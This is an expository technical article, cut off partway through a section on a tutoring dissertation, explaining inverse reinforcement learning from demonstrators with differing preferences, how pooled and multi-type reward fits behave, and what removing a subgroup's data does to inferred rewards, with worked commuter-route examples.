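# Inverse reinforcement learning from people with different preferences, and what removing some of them does

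## Inverse reinforcement learning and the ways demonstrators differ

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of statistical methods for inferring what people want from what they do. An analyst records behaviour, such as the routes that commuters drive, and searches for a reward function, a rule that scores every action in every situation, under which people seeking a high total score would behave roughly as recorded. A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behaviour is used in the inference. IRL suits tasks that people can show more easily than describe. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

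Drivers want different things, but most IRL methods fit one reward function as if they all wanted the same thing. An analyst might later remove some drivers from the data because they withdrew consent, drove badly, or showed a taste for speeding that no route planner should copy. Because a reward function has no separate entry for each person, removing these drivers does not necessarily remove their preferences from the inferred reward. A preference may disappear with the data, or it may stay because other drivers behave similarly. Its weight may also shift to other features of the road and to other people.

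### From recorded behaviour to reward weights

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states s (for example, the junction a driver has reached), actions a (the roads leading out of it), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions.

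In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function is known and the task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL the trajectories are known and the reward is missing. The usual starting point is a linear reward:

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)

Here φ(s,a) lists measurable features of taking action a in state s, such as minutes spent, tolls paid, and whether the road runs beside the river. The reward weights w include one number for each feature. A driver who hates tolls has a large negative weight on tolls.

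The inference summarises the trajectories by their feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature over a set of trajectories or under a policy. Suppose a feature equals 1 on a toll road and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9. A trajectory that is on a toll road only at its first and third steps collects 1 + 0.9² = 1.81, and one that avoids tolls collects 0, so the pair has a toll expectation of 0.905. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected total reward is the dot product of w and its feature expectations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore earns the same reward as the demonstrator under the true weights, even if those weights remain unknown.

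Many policies can share the same feature expectations, though, and many weights can lead to them, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing. The maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008 on, selects the policy whose actions are as random as possible while its feature expectations still match the observed ones. The solution has a simple form. A demonstrator in state s takes action a with probability

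P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s,a) is the reward of the action plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)], with V(s) = λ·log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

V is a smoothed maximum of the Q values. The temperature λ sets how random the demonstrator's choices are, from nearly always taking the best action when λ is low to taking every action with about equal probability when it is very high. At λ = 1, the weights w are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching problem, one for each feature. The analyst has to solve for them together, so a change in the observed amount of one feature can shift the weight on another.

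The fitting procedure that Gleave and Toyer set out is a loop:

1. Start from any guess for w.
2. Work backwards from the last step to compute V and Q for those weights, and from them the probability of every action.
3. Work forwards from the starting state to compute how much of each feature such a demonstrator would collect.
4. Compare these predicted feature expectations with the observed ones. Raise the weight of any feature that the real demonstrators collected more of than predicted, and lower the weight of any that they collected less of.
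5. Return to step 2, and stop when prediction and observation agree.

When the reward is linear and there is plenty of data, step 4 also moves the weights towards those that make the recorded choices most probable, so feature matching and maximum likelihood lead to the same answer.

When each action has only one possible outcome, as a turn at a junction does, the model reduces to a rule that the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this rule in the notation used here. Gleave and Toyer warn against using it when outcomes depend on chance. In those settings, it describes a demonstrator who takes risks too readily, as if a high reward made a lucky outcome more likely.

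A single choice brings all of this down to one line. Let a commuter choose once between the motorway (A) and the river road (B), with one feature that equals 1 for A and 0 for B. Nothing follows the choice, so Q(A) = w and Q(B) = 0, and

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−w/λ))

At λ = 1 this is 1/(1 + exp(−w)), the logit formula from statistics. Suppose 70 of 100 recorded commuters take the motorway. The loop starts at w = 0, which predicts a share of 0.5, or 0.2 below the recorded share. With a step size of 1, the weight rises to 0.2, then to 0.35, and eventually settles at ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, the only weight that predicts 0.7. If all 100 had taken the motorway, no finite weight would fit, and w would keep rising for as long as the loop ran.

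Two other families of IRL differ from this mainly in what they return. Bayesian IRL starts from a prior distribution over reward functions and returns a posterior distribution, in which every reward compatible with the data has some probability. Maximum-margin IRL, which goes back to Ng and Russell's founding paper of 2000, returns one reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than every alternative by the largest possible margin. This requirement is hard to meet when demonstrations are noisy.

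Economists had developed much the same mathematics earlier. Dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that took shape in the 1980s, infers preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust show that its choice probabilities match those of maximum-entropy IRL if the part of utility hidden from the analyst follows an extreme-value distribution. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) traces the same recursion for Q and V through models of route choice. Economists assume that the demonstrator always picks the best option and that the choice looks random only because the analyst cannot see everything the demonstrator sees, whereas IRL treats the demonstrator's behavior as random. The economists' interpretation is more worrying for data from a mix of people, since some of what the analyst treats as noise may be a stable difference between them.

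### What behaviour leaves open

Even unlimited data would not identify a single reward function, because rescaling the reward, adding a constant to it, and an operation called potential shaping all leave optimal behaviour unchanged under certain conditions.

Doubling every weight doesn't change which route is best, but it does change the choices that the maximum-entropy model predicts, because these depend on w/λ, the weight divided by the temperature. At λ = 1, the model predicts that 73 per cent of commuters take the motorway if w = 1, and 88 per cent if w = 2. Doubling λ as well brings the prediction back to 73 per cent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves generally that once the temperature is fixed, the choices determine the scale of the reward. In practice, though, the analyst rarely knows the temperature and sets it to 1 by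 convention, so a fitted weight is the ratio of the strength of a preference to the randomness of the choices.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every step makes no difference if all trajectories have the same number of steps. Routes vary in their number of steps, so Tran and colleagues treat constants as harmless only under a fixed horizon or a controlled episode length. A constant of −1 per road segment would make indifferent drivers prefer routes with fewer segments.

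Potential shaping is less obvious. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it as adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at terminal states. In a trajectory's discounted total, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the total shifts by an amount that depends only on where the trajectory began. For example, if γ = 1 and drivers' trips begin and end outside the old town, one reward function might add 5 points for every entry into the old town and subtract 5 for every exit, while another is the same except that it has no term for the old town. Both predict the same driving, so an analyst who looked only at the weight on entries would wrongly conclude that the drivers like the old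 town.

Inverse reinforcement learning also has degenerate solutions, such as a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) discusses extra constraints that exclude such solutions. The maximum-entropy model also gives some protection, because under a constant reward it predicts an even split between the motorway and the river road, which the 70 to 30 split among the 100 commuters contradicts.

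The ambiguity is large when the reward function is unrestricted. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives two remedies, restricting the form of the reward or fixing the potential Φ by a normalisation. Using a short list of features restricts the form. Two sets of weights then predict the same behaviour only if the difference between them amounts to a shaping term, which a short list usually doesn't allow (the example of entries and exits was constructed as an exception). A weight is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the model's assumptions, would determine it.

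*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour cannot determine the reward of state–action pairs that never occur. Removing demonstrators from a finite data set can create more such pairs. If the removed drivers were the only ones who used the harbour district, a model refitted without them has no data from there, and its predictions for the harbour depend entirely on weights learned on other roads.

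Comparing a reward before and after a deletion therefore requires keeping the temperature, the features and any normalisation fixed, and a weight that is not identifiable supports no conclusion. Comparing predicted behaviour is safer than comparing weights, but Rawat and Rust stress that rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. If a new car park lets trips end inside the old town, the two rewards in the earlier example stop making the same predictions.

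### How demonstrators differ

Two people can differ in any part of the model used to represent them, but only some of those differences are in their preferences.

- Goals. Two neighbours leave the same street at eight, one for an office and the other for a school. They put their reward on different end states.
- Style of reaching a shared goal. Two colleagues drive from that street to the same office, one on the toll motorway and the other along the river. Both want to arrive; their weights on minutes, tolls and scenery differ.
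- Skill or randomness. A learner and a taxi driver both prefer the fastest route, but the learner misses the turning one day in four. The weights can be identical while the temperature differs.
- Planning horizon. Boots at 100 euros last two winters, and boots at 60 last one. Over two winters the cheap boots cost 60 + 60γ, so the durable pair is the better buy for a shopper whose yearly discount factor is above two thirds and the worse buy for anyone below it, although both shoppers want dry feet for little money.
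- Beliefs. A driver makes a detour because she thinks the bridge is closed. Her preferences may be those of everyone else on the road, but she has different transition probabilities in mind.

In robotics, the best documented of these differences is skill. Standard IRL relies on near-optimal demonstrations, and Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, argues that people rarely provide them: robots are hard to steer remotely, they have many joints to control at once, and human attention is limited. One response is to treat the temperature as another unknown. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, gave it a prior distribution and inferred it together with the reward. They report that their estimates of the demonstrator's preferences were accurate even when the demonstrator acted suboptimally, and that the policies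 they derived served those preferences better than the demonstrator's own behaviour had. That success depends on the softmax rule describing the mistakes fairly well, which it does not do for a demonstrator who always misses the same turning.

Planning horizons and beliefs get less attention because analysts usually assume them. Economists often treat the discount factor as known, and they commonly assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe an exception, in which researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs from how they served. The researchers knew the reward in advance, because players serve to win the game, so they attributed suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs about which serves win. Researchers studying commuters don't know the reward in advance. Differences between people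 can sometimes help, though. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that researchers can identify the rewards and the discount factors together by observing experts with different planning horizons.

The basic fitting loop adjusts only w. The analyst fixes λ, γ and the transition probabilities at the same values for everyone, so the loop can account for differences in them only by changing the weights. It fits the learner's missed turnings as a weaker dislike of delay, and the behaviour of the driver with the false belief as a dislike of the bridge. Tran and colleagues similarly warn that, in transport data, a flexible reward can absorb observation errors and the effects of routes that were never available. Some methods fit several reward functions instead of one, but a formal proof shows that behaviour alone is not enough to separate preferences from rationality. A subgroup's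 apparent preference may therefore reflect its inexperience or bad information, and deleting its data removes the effects of preferences, inexperience and bad information together.

### Three meanings of removal

"Removing a subgroup" can refer to three different operations, and the outcome depends on which one the analyst carries out.

The simplest way to remove a subgroup is to delete its trajectories and rerun the whole inference from scratch on the remaining data. In the example of the 100 commuters, 70 took the motorway and 30 took the river road. If 20 of those 30 ask to leave the data, 70 of the remaining 80 commuters took the motorway, a share of 0.875. At λ = 1, the refit gives w = ln 7 ≈ 1.95, where the first fit gave 0.85. The refit uses no data from the 20, but it still reflects a taste for the river road because ten other commuters drove that way.

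An analyst can instead start from the trained model's weights and adjust them to cancel the subgroup's influence. This can save a great deal of computation when the reward function has hundreds of millions of parameters. How much influence it cancels depends on how far the adjustment goes. In the commuter example, one step of the fitting loop on the remaining 80 people, with a step size of 1, moves the weight from 0.85 to 1.02, about a sixth of the way to the refit value.

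The remaining operation is to keep the data and the fitted model but give the subgroup's inferred reward no weight when combining the rewards into a plan or recommendation. This requires a model with more than one reward function. The subgroup's trajectories still affect whatever the model estimated jointly with them, including which reward function it assigned to each of the other commuters.

The residual preference is what remains of the removed subgroup's preference in the inferred reward after any of these operations. Weight transfer is a change that the removal causes in the inferred weight of other features, or in the reward attributed to other people. The commuter example shows a change in the reward attributed to other people. When the weight rose from 0.85 to 1.95, the liking for the motorway attributed to the 80 people who stayed more than doubled, although none of them had changed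 their trips.

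## Fitting one reward function to everyone's demonstrations

When an analyst fits a single linear reward to a mixed group, the fitting loop uses only the group's average feature expectations from the recorded behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on which person collected what.

### Averaging behaviour

Two kinds of commuter now face the earlier choice between the motorway (A) and the river road (B). A fifth of commuters take A on 90 per cent of their trips, and the rest take it on 30 per cent. If everyone records the same number of trips, A's share of the pooled data is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. At λ = 1, the only weight that predicts this share is ln(0.42/0.58) ≈ −0.32.

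| | Share of people | Trips on A | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Majority | 80% | 30% | −0.85 |
| Pooled reward | 100% | 42% | −0.32 |
| Average of the two groups' weights | – | 44% (predicted) | −0.24 |

A weight of −0.32 describes commuters who slightly prefer the river road, but the data contains no such commuters. The minority strongly prefers the motorway, and the majority prefers the river road more strongly than −0.32 indicates (refitting without the minority would give −0.85).

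People have equal influence here only because they all recorded the same number of trips. If each member of the minority recorded five trips for every one recorded by a member of the majority, the minority would supply 100 of every 180 trips, A's share would rise to 63 per cent, and the pooled weight would become +0.55. The pooled reward would then favour the motorway, even though nobody's preferences had changed. To count people rather than trips, an analyst has to average within each person first and then across people.

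Even with equal data, the pooled weight differs from the average of the groups' weights, because the logit curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 lifts A's share from 50 to 73 per cent, while raising it from 3 to 4 lifts the share only from 95 to 98. The pooled share therefore changes little when a strong preference gets stronger. In a second hypothetical population, a fifth of the commuters take A on 99 per cent of their trips and the rest on 27.75 per cent. Together they also take A 42 per cent of the time, so they produce the same pooled weight of −0.32. Their average weight is +0.15, however, so the pooled share doesn't determine even the sign of the average.

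Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that two populations can choose each option in the same proportions and still differ in average reward, unless the probability of a choice rises linearly with the difference in reward.

The average weight isn't obviously a better target, though. Fitted weights also reflect temperature, so averaging them gives a consistent chooser more influence than an erratic one with the same tastes.

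A policy that matches the pooled data gives each person the value of the average recorded trip, measured by that person's own weights. This extends Gleave and Toyer's result for one demonstrator to a group. A route planner that puts everyone on the motorway 42 per cent of the time gives a member of the minority 0.42 × 2.20 ≈ 0.92 per trip, compared with 1.98 from their own driving. A member of the majority gets −0.36 instead of −0.25.

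If the planner uses the pooled reward to pick the best road rather than to imitate the recorded mix, it sends everyone along the river, and the motorway's share falls from 42 per cent to zero.

### Demonstrators who nearly agree

Pooling has a formal defence for people whose preferences differ only a little. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that demonstrator i has weights

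w_i = w* + η_i

where w* is a vector common to everyone and η_i is noise, independent from person to person and with the same distribution for all. Each demonstrator acts optimally for w_i, without random mistakes, and supplies one trajectory. The aim is to find a policy that does well under w*, so disagreement counts as error.

The justification for fitting one reward function to everyone's demonstrations comes from an analogy by the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but make mistakes because of distraction or limited memory, and people may likewise share moral principles that their behaviour only approximates.

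The benchmark is the uniform mixture, which picks one demonstrator at random and follows that person's policy for a whole trajectory. The first theorem compares it with feature matching. Let d be the number of features, each between −1 and 1, and let w* have length at most 1. Let ε be the tolerated error in total reward and δ the tolerated probability of failure. If the number of demonstrators satisfies

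n ≥ 72·d·ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)²)

and each trajectory has at least log(3√d/((1−γ)ε)) / log(1/γ) steps, then the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Any policy whose feature expectations lie within ε/3 of the recorded average earns, under w*, within ε of the uniform mixture.

The proof divides the error into three parts of at most ε/3 each, which come from imperfect matching, cutting trajectories off after finitely many steps, and having finitely many demonstrators. Because the reward is linear and w* has bounded length, a small error in the features can cause only a small error in reward.

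With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 266,000 demonstrators and 44 steps from each. An error of 1 is fairly small here, since no total reward can exceed √10/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 31.6. Halving the error quadruples the number of demonstrators to more than a million. Noothigattu and colleagues say such data sets exist, citing a system for ethical dilemmas built on responses from 1.3 million people.

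The bound is sufficient but not necessary, and far less data was enough in the paper's simulations, which used 50 trajectories of 30 steps in two grid worlds. In one, a boat sails between squares and collects rewards that depend on ten randomly generated features of each square. In the other, a walker fetches a bottle of milk from across a room, soothing crying babies on the way and trying not to disturb the quiet ones. In both, the reward from feature matching was almost the same as the reward from the uniform mixture.

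The theorem holds for any set of individual weights, so the demonstrators don't need to have similar preferences. It also holds for any w* within the length limit, including one person's own weights. It generalizes the commuter calculation, in which pooling gave each person the value of the average trip.

The claim that the average demonstrator does well under w* depends on how like-minded the demonstrators are. Each demonstrator's policy is optimal for their own weights, so any shortfall under w* comes from the noise that separates those weights from w*. Two policies' totals for any feature can differ by at most 2/(1−γ). If the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the inequality in the proof bounds the expected shortfall by 2dσ/(1−γ), which Noothigattu and colleagues summarise as O(dσ). Adding demonstrators does not reduce the expected shortfall, because each new demonstrator's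 weights are just as noisy.

With ten features and γ = 0.9, the limit is 200σ. The total rewards of two policies differ by at most about 63, so the guarantee rules nothing out once σ reaches about 0.32. Each common weight is also about 0.32 if w* has length 1 and is spread evenly over the ten features. The guarantee is therefore informative only when personal deviations are smaller than the shared preference.

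The dependence on the number of features is real in the worst case, as Noothigattu and colleagues show with an example. Only one action in their example has any value under w*, and the remaining actions cover every combination of the other features, which w* ignores. Each demonstrator's noise makes some of those features look attractive, and some action always combines exactly those features, so adding features gives the demonstrator more ways to be wrong.

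In the simulations, the loss also grew with σ. When σ rose from 0.5 to 1, with common weights no larger than 1, the mixture's reward fell from 14.27 to 9.84 in the sailing task and from 3.93 to 0.39 in the milk task.

### Whether any method can beat the average demonstrator

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that in the worst case no algorithm can filter out the noise, even with many people. Their argument uses a single choice among three actions. Action a has features (0.5, 0.5), b has (1, −0.45), and c has (−0.45, 1). If the common weights are (1, 1), a has a reward of 1, while b and c have rewards of 0.55 each.

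If we add Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to both weights, demonstrators whose noise favours the first feature pick b, those whose noise favours the second pick c, and those in between pick a. With these numbers, a third of the demonstrators choose each action. The uniform mixture earns (1 + 0.55 + 0.55)/3 = 0.70, however many people take part.

Noothigattu and colleagues then extend the example to six features by rotating the same pairs of numbers among the actions. There are now three common vectors, each of which makes a different action (a, b or c) the best. They argue that all three vectors produce the same equal shares, so an algorithm cannot tell from the data which vector is the right one. Any algorithm that receives equal shares must give at least one action a probability of one third or less. If that action is the best one, the algorithm earns no more than the uniform mixture.

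This step has a gap because the proof ignores the noise on the four weights that are zero in the common vector, although the model puts noise on all six. With that noise included and σ = 1 throughout, about 41 per cent of demonstrators in this example choose the best action and about 30 per cent choose each of the others. A large sample would then reveal the best action.

The construction works in a narrower case, where people disagree only about the two features that carry weight in the common vector and the analyst doesn't know which two those are. It shows that an analyst who doesn't know how disagreement is distributed may be unable to separate the shared preference from the noise, even with unlimited data. It doesn't prove that this separation is impossible when every weight has independent noise.

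Noothigattu and colleagues also give an algorithm that can beat the average demonstrator when there is only one state, so each person makes a single choice, the noise is Gaussian, and the best action is identifiable. The algorithm searches for the common vector that would reproduce the observed share of every action. This search has no false minima if the differences between the actions' features are linearly independent, which requires the number of features to be at least the number of actions minus one.

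In tests with 500 simulated demonstrators choosing among three actions like those above, the algorithm reliably found the best action in many settings where the other two were both more popular, so choosing the most popular action failed. If b and c are about equally popular, the most likely common vector lies between the two extremes, where a is the best action.

That inference depends entirely on assuming a common vector. Two groups, one that cares only about the first feature and one that cares only about the second, would also choose b and c. Then a would be a compromise between the groups, not a preference they share.

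### When there is no common preference

The formal definition of like-mindedness allows separate camps, because it permits noise that takes only two values. In the running example, the common weight could be the average, −0.24, with a deviation of +2.44 for the minority and −0.61 for the majority. The standard deviation σ is then 1.22, about five times the size of the common weight, so a guarantee proportional to σ is no longer useful. With several features, the independence assumption is also likely to fail, because people who dislike tolls may have other tastes in common.

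Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that when reward functions differ greatly, the combined policy "may not represent coherent behavior". For example, suppose commuters also have a third route that mixes the motorway and the river road, and one feature measures the fraction of the trip spent on the motorway. The motorway scores 1, the river road 0, and the mixed route 0.5. Half the commuters always take the motorway and half always take the river road.

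The average of the model's one feature is 0.5, and a pooled weight of 0 matches it exactly. With that weight, the maximum-entropy model puts a third of the trips on each route, including the mixed route that nobody took. A separate feature for the mixed route would correct the prediction, but the analyst would have to know that it was needed.

Noothigattu and colleagues also warn in their ethics statement that a learned policy may behave badly if the demonstrators' values do not centre on a reasonable moral system, so demonstrators should be chosen carefully. Collecting more data from the same people would only make the estimate of where their values centre more precise.

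Later work by one of the same researchers drops the common vector. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses voting rules to combine the policy preferences of people with different reward functions. Voting rules usually need a list of candidates, and there are infinitely many policies. The paper therefore treats each policy as a point in the space of achievable state–action frequencies and expresses a person's ranking through volumes in that space. This allows voting rules such as approval voting and the Borda count to work on policies. However, the method needs each person's own reward function, which a pooled fit doesn't supply.

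### Comparisons are pooled by a different rule

Analysts can also learn rewards by asking people which of two options they prefer. Chatbot developers do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where annotators compare pairs of responses. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each option a utility u. It predicts how often people prefer x to y by applying the logit formula for the two roads to u(x) − u(y).

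Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting one such model to people who disagree ranks the options by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate utility for every option.

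The reason is similar to feature matching. Halpern and colleagues explain that, at the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its observed win rate, so an option with a higher observed win rate must have a higher utility. Both methods match averages, but a demonstration is a choice from everything available rather than between two options, as in a comparison.

This can change the winner. The following example, with three options and three groups of people, comes from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, except for the last row, on first choices, which is added here. The Borda counts treat each option as tying with itself.

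| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Share who would choose it first | 60% | 30% | 10% |

X has the highest average utility, and most people prefer it to Y and most prefer it to Z. If everyone chose freely among all three options in their demonstrations, a pooled reward with a separate weight for each option would also put X first. Fitting the reward to pooled pairwise comparisons instead puts Y first, because 90 per cent of people prefer Y to Z and only 60 per cent prefer X to Z. The fitted model predicts that about 54 per cent of people choose Y over X, but only 40 per cent do.

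Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The low-income minority badly needs the information. A chatbot trained on the pooled comparisons learns to leave it out, even though including it would give higher average utility.

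No algorithm can always determine from comparisons alone which option has the higher average utility, and an example with two options is enough to prove it. Suppose half the people value an option at 3 and half at −1, relative to an alternative worth 0, so its average utility is +1. If the values are instead 1 and −3, the average is −1, but the comparisons still split evenly.

A condition similar to like-mindedness applies here too. If people's deviations from the average utility are independent across options and have the same distribution for each, then under mild conditions the pooled ranking agrees with average utility. The distribution is not the same for the Pell Grant, because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about ordinary content.

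How much the Borda winner can lose depends on how consistently people choose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the loss using a parameter β, which is higher when choices are less random. With utilities between 0 and 1 and unlimited data, the bound guarantees at least 85 per cent of the best achievable average utility when β = 1, but only about 16 per cent when β = 5. Halpern and colleagues report that when each person supplies one comparison, every rule can lose by a factor of roughly β/2 in the worst case for large β, so the shortage of information is part of the problem.

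The Borda result also no longer applies when the options share a short list of features, as they do in most IRL. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a linear reward can rank one option above another even though every annotator prefers the second. All the comparisons share the same few weights, so the fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to do better on others that affect the total error more.

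Observing the same person repeatedly provides some of the missing information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) builds on the result that one comparison per user cannot reveal average utility, and studies how many comparisons per user are enough. For linear rewards, Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per annotator can identify the whole distribution of preference types under mild structural conditions.

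The commuters' trips contain similar evidence. For two trips, the pooled reward predicts that 0.42² ≈ 17.6 per cent of people will take the motorway both times. The true figure is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 23.4 per cent, because people who take it on one trip are more likely to take it on the other. Methods that fit several reward functions can use this excess to separate the groups.

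## Learning separate reward functions for groups and individuals

Methods that fit several reward functions use each person's repeated choices to work out which demonstrators want similar things. They differ mainly in what the analyst has to supply, which may be the number of reward types, labels for each person's type, or an assumption about what everyone has in common.

### Sorting people and fitting rewards in one loop

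The standard method comes from *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babes-Vroman et al., 2011). It assumes that each trajectory comes from one of K reward types, and that the analyst knows K but not which type produced each trajectory.

If the analyst knew the types, the problem would reduce to K separate runs of ordinary IRL. If the analyst knew the rewards, it would be easy to calculate which type each trajectory probably came from. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general statistical procedure for data with missing labels, alternates between these two easier problems:

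1. Guess K sets of reward weights, and the share ρ_k of trajectories that belongs to each type k.
2. For every trajectory, compute the membership probability of each type.
3. Refit each type's weights to all the trajectories, counting each one in proportion to its membership probability. Set each share to the average membership probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

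Step 2 is Bayes' rule. For a trajectory τ with actions a_t in states s_t,

P(k|τ) = ρ_k·Π_t P_k(a_t|s_t) / Σ_j ρ_j·Π_t P_j(a_t|s_t)

where P_k is the choice rule under type k's reward, and Π_t multiplies over all the steps. The chances of reaching each next state cancel out, because the model gives every type the same transition probabilities. Step 3 is the fitting loop for a single reward, with a weighted average in place of the plain average of the observed features.

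In the commuter example, a fifth of people belong to a motorway type, which takes the motorway (A) on 90 per cent of trips, and the rest belong to a river type, which takes it on 30 per cent. Suppose the analyst has these values right and treats each commuter's three recorded trips as one trajectory. For someone who took the motorway on all three trips, the motorway type contributes 0.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.146 and the river type 0.8 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.022. The membership probability for the motorway type is 0.146/(0.146 + 0.022) ≈ 0.87. For someone who took it on two of the three, the probability is only 0.24, because the motorway type rarely takes the river road.

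An analyst doesn't start with the right values. Suppose the first guess is that the types are equally common and have weights of +1 and −1. The table shows the membership probabilities for 1,000 commuters whose records match the two groups' average behaviour.

| Motorway trips | Commuters | Motorway type, starting guess | Motorway type, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 167 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
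| 2 of 3 | 200 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 1 of 3 | 358 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0 of 3 | 275 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |

The refit for the motorway type counts each commuter in the top row as 0.95 of a person, each one in the next row as 0.73, and so on. This makes the motorway's share of trips 69.6 per cent, so the type's weight moves from 1 to 0.83. The same calculation for the river type gives a share of 22.4 per cent and a weight of −1.24. The estimated size of the motorway type falls from 50 to 41 per cent.

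The estimates are still far from the true values of 2.20, −0.85 and 20 per cent, and the next round moves the motorway weight only to 0.87. They improve slowly because three trips are too few to identify most people's types with confidence.

No round can make the recorded behaviour less probable under the model, but the loop may settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall, so analysts usually run it from several starting points. They must also avoid giving all K types the same starting weights, because everyone's membership probabilities would then equal the types' shares, every type would be refitted in the same way, and the types would never separate.

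These early methods produce a reward function for each type and, for each trajectory, the probability that it belongs to each type. Their main weaknesses are the choice of K, the number of types, and the feature list. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) points out that their results depend heavily on how well the analyst chose the features by hand. An analyst can also let the types differ in temperature, or how randomly they act, but must then distinguish differences in preferences from differences in skill.

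### What short records cost

After a single motorway trip, the probability that a person belongs to the minority type is 0.2 × 0.9/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43. This is more than double the initial 0.2 but still below one half. An analyst who assigns each person to the more likely type after one trip therefore puts everyone in the river type, and the model no longer includes the minority.

With three trips per commuter, the same rule assigns commuters to the motorway type only if they took the motorway every time. It misclassifies 27 per cent of the minority, and 13 per cent of the people it assigns to the motorway type belong to the majority. With ten trips, these error rates fall to about 1 and 4 per cent.

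EM avoids forcing people into one type, but because their types are uncertain, each type's reward still depends partly on people outside the group it is supposed to describe. This matters when an analyst wants to delete a type. At the true values with three trips each, about 31 per cent of the data weight behind the motorway type's reward comes from commuters of the river type whose records look similar. With one trip each, 61 per cent does. This does not bias the reward when there is unlimited data and the model is right, because these trips make up for the minority's trips that EM assigns to the other type.

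Records can also be too short for any method. With one trip per person, the data contains only the motorway's 42 per cent share, which many other populations would also produce. Two trips per person are still too few. Suppose half the commuters in another town take the motorway on 66 per cent of trips and half on 18 per cent. The overall share is again 42 per cent, and (0.66² + 0.18²)/2 = 23.4 per cent of people take the motorway on both trips, as in the running example. No amount of two-trip data would distinguish this evenly split town from one with a small, committed minority. A third trip would, because 16.7 per cent of commuters take the motorway on all three trips in the running example and 14.7 per cent do in the other town.

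The earlier result that two comparisons per person can be enough evidently depends on conditions that this example doesn't meet. Every trip here offers the same options, and trips with different options would reveal more about each person's preferences.

An analyst also has to link each commuter's trips. If the data set has no names and treats each trip as a separate trajectory, it loses all information about repeated behaviour, however many trips each commuter made.

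### An application to students

Most tests of these methods use simulated robots, but *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026), a dissertation, applies EM to students' decisions in a tutoring program for probability. Before each problem, the students chose whether to solve it alone, read a worked solution, or share the steps with the program. A student might be trying to learn as much as possible or to finish quickly, so a single reward function may misdescribe the students.

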